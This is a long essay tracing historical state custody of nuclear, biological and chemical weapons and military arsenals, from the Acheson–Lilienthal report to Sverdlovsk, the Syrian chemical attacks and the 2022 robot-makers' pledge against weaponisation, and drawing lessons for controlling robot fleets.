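A monopoly within the United States could not stop other countries from building bombs. In January 1946 the government asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the head of a telephone company, to study how international control might work. They produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after a senior State Department official and the consultants' chairman.

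Most early proposals would have banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to catch cheats. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began with this idea but rejected it, partly because nuclear power and bombs require largely the same steps. An inspector who found a uranium plant would not know what it was for. They also cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to understand the technology as well as the operators did, yet few talented scientists would want to spend their careers checking other people's work. Every government would also suspect its rivals of cheating and have a reason to cheat first.

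They proposed instead to transfer the dangerous work from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissile material, and conduct all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could keep other research and the safer kinds of reactor, under licence. This division would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at its owner's intentions.

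The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and destroy its stock once the Authority was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would agree to ban the bomb, destroy existing weapons within three months and then arrange controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks went on without much progress until November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress.

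Each side asked the other to give up its protection first. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories to foreigners. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have lost their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Wu also faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet government needed. While it was asking others to share, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific in July 1946 and passed a secrecy law in August. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and perhaps no plan would have persuaded him to stop.

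Governments later settled for something closer to the inspection system that Barnard and colleagues had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own themselves, and a 1970 treaty committed most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. Barnard and colleagues were probably too pessimistic about inspection, but their warning that it needs many skilled people still seems right. The warning applies to robots too, since inspectors checking a fleet's software would need to understand it about as well as the engineers who wrote it.

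### What the monopoly achieved

As far as anyone knows, no private person or group has ever had a nuclear bomb, and no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authorisation. These are great successes, achieved by dictatorships as well as democracies.

State control's share of the credit is uncertain, because making fissile material is so difficult that a private group would probably have failed even if it had been legal. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there, but it never came close to building a bomb. Design is a much smaller obstacle. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a design that experts thought would probably work.

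The main achievement of state control was to guard what the state had already made, since a group that cannot make plutonium might still steal it. Governments also added safeguards against unauthorised use, such as coded locks on warheads and a rule that nobody may handle a weapon alone.

The perfect record is also limited evidence that the risk of accidents is low. If the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion somewhere in the world had been 3.7% every year since 1946, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 5% (0.963^80). A yearly risk of 2% or 3% would make such a record more likely, so the record alone cannot rule it out. Near misses are therefore important evidence about the size of the risk.

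### Accidents and lost track

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, fell to the ground. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at a government weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see his assessment until 2013.

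Five years after Goldsboro, another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The United States had been keeping armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. It ended these flights in 1968, after another crash in Greenland.

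In August 2007, airmen at Minot air base in North Dakota were supposed to load a bomber with cruise missiles carrying dummy warheads, but six of the missiles had real nuclear ones. Several people failed to make checks that would have revealed the mistake. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and stood there for hours more. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the warheads were missing from their bunker. The Air Force's civilian head and its top general lost their jobs in 2008, partly because of this failure.

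Goldsboro was a hardware failure, and better engineering has made a similar one less likely. Minot is a more worrying precedent for robots. The Air Force had strict procedures and a limited number of weapons, and it regarded every one as extraordinarily dangerous, yet it lost track of six because people had grown used to the routine. An army with a hundred thousand robots would move some of them every day and probably take less care with each one.

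### What secrecy hid

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how the body excretes it. The doctors appear to have told almost none of the patients what the injections contained. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A committee appointed by President Clinton reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used doses too small to do much harm, according to the committee, but many of the subjects had no opportunity to refuse.

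The AEC also hid a deliberate release of radioactive material from the people who lived around Hanford. In December 1949, operators there released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Winds carried the iodine over farms and towns. The government did not warn residents, who found out only after it made thousands of pages of documents public in 1986.

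In March 1979, about half the core of a privately owned reactor melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Walker and Wellock report that fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, about one four-hundredth of the deliberate release at Hanford, yet some 144,000 people left the area over five days while journalists and officials argued about the danger. The reactor's strong containment building, which its licence required, explains much of the difference between the two releases. Publicity also mattered, because families near Three Mile Island could leave and complain, while those near Hanford did not know about the release. The Three Mile Island accident also led regulators to tighten their rules.

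Hanford stopped making plutonium in the late 1980s but still stores more than 200 million litres of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have probably leaked. The clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Serious work began only after outsiders gained legal power over the site. In 1984 a federal court ruled that another of the Energy Department's weapons plants had to obey an ordinary hazardous-waste law, and in 1989 the department signed an agreement that let Washington State enforce clean-up deadlines at Hanford.

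Other governments did worse than the American one. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant Mayak and contaminated a large area. The authorities moved thousands of people from their homes but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Elections and courts may have made the American programme somewhat safer, but for four decades they did little about hazards that voters and judges could not see.

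### Insiders

Secrecy was also supposed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but it failed quickly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

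Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and its own scientists would have built a bomb eventually. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the wartime project that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind. Hatz (2025) summarises his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The harsh penalties of the 1946 Act came too late to deter Fuchs, who had passed on his most valuable information a year earlier. They might not have stopped him anyway, since he acted from conviction.

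The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan twice used his access as an insider to spread nuclear technology. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company, and he took designs for its centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) home to Pakistan. He then ran the laboratory that enriched the uranium for Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s until 2003 his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and it also gave Libya a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and its managers said they had not known what the parts were for. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

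Pakistan's government has maintained that Khan acted without its approval. Many outside analysts doubt that he could have used state aircraft and shipped heavy equipment without the help of senior officers. If they are right, the state itself was partly behind the sales, and a state monopoly does nothing to prevent that. Either way, a trusted insider in a government programme was able to spread the technology without any private nuclear programme.

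### When the state collapses

The Soviet Union had close to 30,000 nuclear warheads when it dissolved in December 1991. They were spread across several new countries, with about 1,900 long-range ones in Ukraine. The command system kept working, and Russia had collected all the warheads by the end of 1996. The fissile material was less secure. Guards and scientists went unpaid for months, and many plants had no exact record of how much uranium or plutonium they held, because they had relied on closed borders and the secret police to prevent theft.

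In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. He knew that the institute wrote off a few per cent of its uranium as normal losses, so he took home a little at a time and kept it on his balcony. Police caught him only by luck, when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen batteries. He had about 6% of the 25 kilograms that international inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb.

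The remedy came largely from abroad. In late November 1991 the US Congress passed a law, proposed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that allowed the American government to spend $400 million in the first year on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme later paid for storage sites, fences and safer railway wagons, and helped to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads. In a secret operation in 1994, an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some 24 bombs by the inspectors' measure, from a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country.

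So far as anyone knows, none of the stolen material has ended up in a bomb. Preventing that took foreign money, co-operative officials in the new states and perhaps some luck. If a state with a large robot army collapsed, foreign governments might find it much harder to help. Smirnov had no idea who would buy his uranium, but a hungry sergeant with a truckload of working robots could sell them to a local warlord or a warehouse.

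### How far the comparison holds

In 1946 Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy came from clay or iron. The bomb needed uranium, which few places had in useful quantities and few people wanted for anything else. Robots are much closer to the clay or iron case, because most of their parts are common and only legged robots need strong joints, which are scarcer.

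The other large difference is civilian demand. Walker and Wellock quote a 1957 business symposium that expected no quick profits from nuclear power for about a decade. Congress had nonetheless loosened the state monopoly, mainly because it feared that other countries would get ahead. Businesses already have far stronger reasons to want robots, and governments already worry about falling behind China. If Congress ever passed a robot monopoly as broad as the 1946 nuclear monopoly, it would therefore probably not last as long. A state monopoly on very large fleets, with most robots left in private hands, would resemble the later nuclear arrangement, in which companies own reactor fuel and only the state owns bombs.

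Even that arrangement relied on physics. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fissile material, and power-station fuel cannot explode like a bomb, however much of it a company buys. Robots have no such natural threshold. The danger from a robot army grows roughly in proportion to its size, and new software may turn harmless machines into useful soldiers overnight. Any limit on fleet size would therefore be more arbitrary than the AEC's limits, and companies could keep arguing about whether to raise it.

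Critics of nuclear comparisons in AI policy make similar objections. Hatz lists several, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect and that private firms do much of the research. She replies that a precedent can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail elsewhere. The objection about detection is weaker for robots, which need factories and take up space.

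The nuclear record is least informative about the danger that a ruler will turn robots on his own people. A ruler cannot use a hydrogen bomb to clear a square or arrest a judge. In August 1991 the men who detained Gorbachev also cut him off from the equipment he would have used to order a nuclear strike, but this gave them no way to disperse the crowd around the Russian parliament. State ownership of nuclear weapons has coexisted with democracy for 80 years partly because the weapons are useless for ordinary coercion. Robots could be used for such coercion, so this coexistence is poor evidence that a state monopoly on robots would be safe for citizens.

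Hanford's record is better evidence about what a government might do with a robot fleet that outsiders could not inspect. Officials there wanted plutonium and were not trying to oppress anyone, but secrecy spared them from explaining the harm to the people who suffered it. This could happen with any state-owned technology, however common its parts, and it suggests that the state's own robots need an inspector from outside the department that uses them. The inspector would also need the power to publish, since the AEC kept the results of the 1971 cooling tests quiet even though it had experts who understood them.

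The thefts suggest that public ownership alone would not make robots secure, because Fuchs, Smirnov and Khan all had official access to what they took. Robots are easier to count than uranium powder, so a plant that lost them one at a time would notice sooner. But an inventory would not reveal a change to their software. An engineer with a secret loyalty could therefore take control of the whole fleet without removing any robots, whereas an insider stealing uranium had to get it out of the building before he could use it.

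## The record with biological and chemical weapons and army arsenals

Germs, nerve gas and rifles are much easier to make or steal than nuclear weapons, so they are a harder test of the claim that dangerous things are safest in government hands.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. The treaty forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. In April 1974, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to do civilian medical work. It became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme known, with 30,000 to 40,000 staff and several factories that could make either medicines or weapons.

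Western governments badly underestimated the programme until 1989, when the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and reported that it was ten times larger than they had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, its second most senior scientist, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed secret for about fifteen years. This weakens the hope that a government could not build a robot army in secret because too many people would know about it.

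Inspectors might have struggled anyway, because much of the research had a plausible medical purpose. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes how Soviet and later Russian scientists made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics. The scientists said they wanted a live vaccine that doctors could give together with antibiotics. In other work, scientists added genes that let the bacteria overcome a standard vaccine in animals, ostensibly to study the immune system.

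The programme's worst known accident happened at an army laboratory called Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. On 2 April 1979, a cloud of anthrax spores drifted across the southern part of the city. At least 66 people died, though witnesses put the number at about 105 and one article suggested as many as a thousand. The death toll remains uncertain because the KGB took away the hospital records.

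The military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, after at least 14 patients had died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and uninspected meat was confiscated and burned at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Soviet physicians repeated the official explanation in the United States in 1988. Several scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

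They could collect that evidence only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's two visits to the city, in 1992 and 1993. The team started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They checked the names against gravestones and the notes of pathologists who had performed 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives about where each victim had lived and worked.

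The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it. The classes began on 2 April and the men went home every evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores during the day that week. Airport weather records showed the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but in less than 2% of reports for the rest of the month. Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

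Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern. The team estimated from the death rate at a factory in the strip that the leak had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had already told a newspaper in 1992, when he was Russia's president, that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

Outsiders could not get into the city for thirteen years, and their investigation then succeeded largely because spores, wind and gravestones had left traces that the KGB could not confiscate. A robot fleet that injured people would leave fewer such traces outside its own command logs.

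### The anthrax letters

The United States ended its biological weapons programme around 1970 but kept studying the same germs to defend against them, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland, mailed the anthrax spores and acted alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins created and looked after, and found that he worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

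There are reasons to doubt the FBI's case against Ivins. It was largely circumstantial, according to ProPublica's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax*, and the bureau had to rule out as many as 419 other people with access to the flask or to spores that Ivins had shared. The FBI had earlier investigated Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory, and cleared him after deciding that he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was stored.

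The FBI also asked the US National Academies to check the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it, because some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently. The powder could not have come straight from the flask, so whoever made it would have needed to grow fresh spores. The reviewers couldn't say how much skill this required, and thought it might have taken from two or three days to several months. They took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

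If Ivins was innocent, the army's custody looks only slightly better. The letters contained the Ames strain, which researchers isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the army laboratory. Laboratories around the world later received it too. The killer therefore probably had access to one of those laboratories, but was not necessarily a government employee.

The army had also missed warnings about Ivins. He had named his psychiatrist on official forms, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. CBS News reports that an expert panel concluded his history would have disqualified him from the security clearance that gave him access to anthrax. According to Rutgers New Jersey Medical School, he lost his laboratory access only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home. A second panel recommended checking people who work with dangerous germs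 every three years instead of every five.

More frequent checks might help, but very few people with a psychiatric history hurt anyone. Strict screening would therefore exclude many harmless scientists and still miss a calm person with a grievance. It seems more reliable to arrange the work so that a single insider can't do much damage. Under nuclear rules, no one may handle a weapon alone, and the equivalent for a robot fleet would be to have a second engineer approve every software change.

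### From unknown numbers of smallpox laboratories to two

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last known natural case in the world. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease too but recovered. Parker's studio was on the floor above a laboratory that kept the virus. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) considered whether the virus had reached her through the air, on equipment or through another person, but came to no definite conclusion. A court later dismissed the safety regulator's case against the university, and the route of infection is still unexplained. In 1973 a similar escape from a London laboratory had killed two people.

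Both laboratories belonged to academic institutions, so these deaths are not direct evidence about military custody, but they helped persuade governments that fewer places should hold the virus. In 1976, with eradication in sight, nobody knew how many laboratories had it, according to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in a history of the eradication campaign. By April 1979, eight laboratories in seven countries were known to hold it. Today only two are authorised to do so, a US government laboratory in Atlanta and a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

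Keeping the virus in fewer laboratories lowers the chance of a leak. If each laboratory independently has a 1% chance of a serious leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak is about 7.7% a year with eight laboratories (1 − 0.99^8) and about 2% with two. Two sites are also easier to inspect. The World Health Organization (WHO) must inspect both every two years, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to the Russian site in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. Neither site is known to have caused an outbreak since the other laboratories gave up their stocks.

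Restricting the smallpox virus to two governments is probably the best example of successful state custody outside the nuclear field. But one of the two was the Soviet Union, whose military scientists had turned a strain of the virus into a weapon. The restriction therefore reduced the risk of accidents but left the virus with a government that had secretly prepared to use it. The arithmetic above does not cover the risk of deliberate use, because it includes only accidental leaks by well-meaning custodians.

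Official counts can also be wrong. In 2014 a scientist found decades-old vials of smallpox in a US government laboratory in Maryland that had no permission to keep them. A review described in The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* found that neither agency involved had made one person responsible for the storage space and its contents. Governments agreed in 1996 to destroy the official stocks by June 1999, according to WHO, but have kept them for research.

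### The looting of Albania and Libya

Albania's communist government stored huge quantities of weapons to arm the whole population against an invasion. In early 1997, several years after communism ended, a series of pyramid schemes collapsed and much of the country lost its savings. Protests turned into a rebellion. Soldiers and police left their posts in March, and crowds emptied the army's depots.

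Looters took an estimated 550,000 to 650,000 firearms, roughly one for every five or six Albanians, along with ammunition, grenades and mines. About 2,000 people died in the violence that year, many from stray bullets and accidents. An Italian-led force of about 7,000 foreign troops helped restore order, but by the mid-2000s collection programmes had recovered only a little over 200,000 weapons. Many of the rest went over the border to Kosovo, where ethnic Albanian rebels began a large uprising against Serbian rule in 1998.

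Libya's government lost control of its arsenals in a similar way in 2011, when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO bombing. Estimates of the number of firearms lost range from 250,000 to 700,000. The most worrying losses were portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can fire at an airliner. Gaddafi had bought about 20,000 of these over several decades, by American estimates. Bombing destroyed some, and teams paid by foreign governments had found about 5,000 by early 2012. Nobody could account for all the rest, though many were probably too old to work.

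United Nations investigators later traced Libyan weapons to at least a dozen countries. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi returned to Mali well armed and started a rebellion in January 2012. Malian officers angry at how the government was handling the rebellion seized power in March, and by the summer Islamist groups controlled the north.

State ownership made these losses larger because the whole country's weapons were in a few hundred depots that relied on the same soldiers to guard them. If thousands of private owners had held the weapons, no crowd could have taken them all in a fortnight. But those owners would already have been armed, and many would probably have joined the fighting.

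Looters would get less use out of robots than out of rifles. A Kalashnikov works for decades with little maintenance, while a robot needs charging, spare parts and software. An army could also make its robots require a code to start. This would stop a crowd from using them, but not officers who had the codes and had just lost their salaries. In Libya, some of the most effective looters were units that had been guarding the weapons.

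### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo boarded underground trains in Tokyo with plastic bags of sarin, a nerve agent. They punctured the bags with sharpened umbrella tips and got off. The sarin killed 13 people, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands needed treatment. Many more would probably have died if the sarin had been pure or the cult had sprayed it instead of letting it evaporate.

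No government had supplied the weapon. Aum had bought the ingredients through front companies and built a chemical plant at its base near Mount Fuji. In 1993 it had also sprayed liquid anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but harmed nobody because it had used a vaccine strain. It had bought two remote-controlled helicopters to spread chemicals, but crashed both in tests.

The police had many warnings. A lawyer preparing a case against the cult disappeared with his wife and baby son in November 1989, and a cult badge turned up in their home. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto, where Aum was waiting for judges to decide a land dispute. The police focused on an innocent man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was in a coma from it. In July people living near the cult's base complained of a foul smell, and by the end of the year police had found traces of a sarin by-product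 in the soil there. A newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police finally planned a large raid for 22 March, but the cult learned that a raid was coming and attacked on 20 March.

Several things slowed the police down. Regional forces each held part of the evidence and shared little of it. Officers were cautious about searching Aum because it was a registered religious organisation and the police had persecuted religious groups before 1945. Japan also had no specific ban on making or possessing sarin until April 1995, a month after the attack.

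The Japanese sarin case is the strongest one for restricting dangerous things to the state, because a private group made a weapon of mass murder and the authorities could not easily act until the group had used it. If possession had been a crime, the soil sample alone might have justified a search. But Japan could have banned private possession without its government owning any sarin. The case therefore supports only one part of a state monopoly on powerful robots, the ban on private possession.

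A large robot fleet would also be easier for police to find than the small laboratory in which Aum could make enough sarin for the attack. But a private owner would have more lawful reasons to keep a warehouse full of robots than a cult had to keep sarin.

### A ban that includes governments

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, no member state may make, keep or use chemical weapons, and each must pass laws that forbid its citizens to do so. 193 countries have joined, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not.

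The Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban all poisonous chemicals, because industry needs some of them. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and manufacturers use phosgene, a deadly gas in the First World War, to make plastics. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or research into protection against toxic chemicals, and holds types and amounts that fit that use. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts chlorine into bombs breaks the treaty.

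Lists of chemicals make the definition easier to enforce. Sarin and other agents with hardly any peaceful use are on the strictest list, and a country may have no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Companies may trade in more useful chemicals but must report large amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit their factories. The treaty also lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that others would retaliate.

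Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Albania, which had found 16 tonnes of mustard agent in a forgotten bunker, was the first to finish destroying its stock, in 2007. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon in the world in July 2023. It is hard to think of another case in which so many governments have given up an entire class of weapons and allowed foreigners to observe the process.

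Syria shows how a government can cheat. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by June 2014. But it had kept some back. International investigators found that its air force used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing about 90 people, and chlorine at Douma a year later, killing 43. Russia, Assad's ally, used its United Nations veto in 2017 to end the mandate of the first group of investigators. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was humiliating but did not stop anyone. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need inspection.

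Syria still gave up most of its declared arsenal, including many tonnes that militias might have looted during the civil war. The comparison with Biopreparat, the Soviet germ programme, also favours inspection. Investigators found many of the gaps in Syria's declaration within a few years by taking samples and interviewing staff, whereas the world learned the size of Biopreparat only from two defectors.

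The treaty's test of type and amount might suit robots well. Regulators could check whether the number, strength and software of a fleet fit the owner's stated business. A parcel company with 20,000 slow wheeled robots would pass, while a property developer with 5,000 humanoids trained to move in formation would have to explain why it needed them. A fixed limit of, say, 5,000 robots would be too low for the parcel company and too high for a nightclub. But officials would have to use their judgement, and companies would challenge their decisions in court.

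Governments would be much less likely to also give up their own robots. Armies could give up chemical weapons fairly easily because masks and protective suits reduce their effect and the wind can blow gas back on those who use it. Robots are already so useful in Ukraine that no army expecting a war would want to be without them, which helps explain why treaty talks on autonomous weapons have been slow.

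### Judging custody from its failures

Private custody would not obviously have prevented most of these disasters, since companies also employ people with grievances and looters can break into private warehouses. But governments could hide what went wrong much more easily than private owners could. A private factory that released anthrax over a city would have faced health inspectors, police and compensation claims, whereas the Soviet state owned the laboratory in Sverdlovsk and also controlled the police, the newspapers and the courts. Democracies are better in this respect, but it still took an outside review to expose the weak points in the FBI's case against Ivins.

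A collection of disasters also exaggerates how often custody fails, because few people write about depots that lose nothing. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world's armed forces had about 133 million firearms in 2017. On the higher estimates, Albania and Libya together lost about 1.35 million, or 1% of that number. Most armies go decades without a comparable loss. That percentage is still a poor guide to the harm, because the losses came all at once, in places where no police were left to deal with the consequences.

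Secrecy makes the record look better than it is. If the Soviet Union had survived, many scientists might still believe that the Sverdlovsk victims ate bad meat, and historians would count Compound 19 as a success. Nobody knows how many other accidents officials have explained away.

Governments also can't be compared fairly with private owners of most of these weapons, because few companies have ever kept nerve gas or smallpox for long. This is partly because governments forbid it, so a low number of private disasters might mean only that the ban works. Firearms are an exception. The same research group estimates that civilians hold about 857 million, more than six times the military total, and many people die from private guns every year in ordinary crimes and suicides. Governments have lost weapons less often, but when one loses control of its arsenal, or uses it against its own people,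 thousands may die within a year.

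## Safeguards run by companies

A government that wants to use weapons against its own people usually has to buy them, and a robot fleet also needs software, repairs and spare parts for years afterwards. The companies that supply a fleet could therefore restrain armies as well as private customers, if they were willing to turn down the business.

### How a maker can restrain its robots

The simplest method is to refuse certain customers. Managers enforce a sales policy themselves, and they or a new owner can drop it at any time. The policy also stops working once a customer resells the machine. DJI, the Chinese firm that makes most of the world's small civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want anyone to use its products in combat. Both armies kept getting DJI drones in large numbers through other countries.

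Contract terms can restrict a buyer after the sale, but the maker has to find out about a breach and then sue or withdraw its service. People injured by the robot usually cannot enforce a contract they never signed, and the maker and buyer can agree to change it at any time. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot and let strangers fire it over the internet. The event went ahead even though Boston Dynamics condemned it and the company's terms forbid using Spot to hurt or intimidate people.

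A remote lock is much harder to ignore. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where it would not start because its sellers had locked it remotely, without needing a court's help. The company can remove such a lock whenever it likes, but a government may order it to do so, and a skilled hacker may be able to remove the lock without the company's help. Refusing to send updates is a weaker safeguard, since a robot that already works will usually keep working for some time.

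Finally, a maker can train the AI model that steers the robot to refuse some orders, as with law-following AI. The rule applies even when nobody at the company is watching. The maker can remove this rule by training a new version, and so can a customer with a copy of the model and the skill to retrain it.

All four methods restrain customers but not the company itself, which can still change its mind. Remote locks also give the company power over robots it has already sold.

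### The 2022 pledge and a company that went the other way

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other firms (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree) published an open letter against arming their robots. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was worried about individuals fixing weapons to robots they had bought, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). He said the public would accept robots only if it could trust them, and he also wanted laws against misuse.

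The main promise in ANYbotics' letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* is that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". The firms also promised not to arm their robotics software or help others do so, to review customers' plans "when possible", and to look for technical features that would reduce the risk. They set no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to check it.

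The letter contains no commitment on government weapons programmes. Its signatories say only that they take no issue with the existing technologies that nations use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. An army could buy a robot that another firm had designed as a weapon, and no signatory would have to object. It could also use an unarmed Spot to scout a building before soldiers attacked it. The US immigration agency's planned purchase of Spot robots would not break the pledge either.

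No signatory is publicly known to have sold an armed general-purpose robot since then, but other people have armed the signatories' products. American marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog in 2023. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, because anyone can buy its cheaper models from a shop and pass them on to the military.

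The pledge did not restrict firms that never signed it. Robot101's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) added a note within two months about another Chinese company, which had built a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped into place by a drone. Ghost Robotics, an American competitor of Boston Dynamics, sold robots to the military, and arms manufacturers fitted some of them with guns. Ghost Robotics' chief executive at the time said the firm sold only to the American and allied governments but would not dictate how they used the machines.

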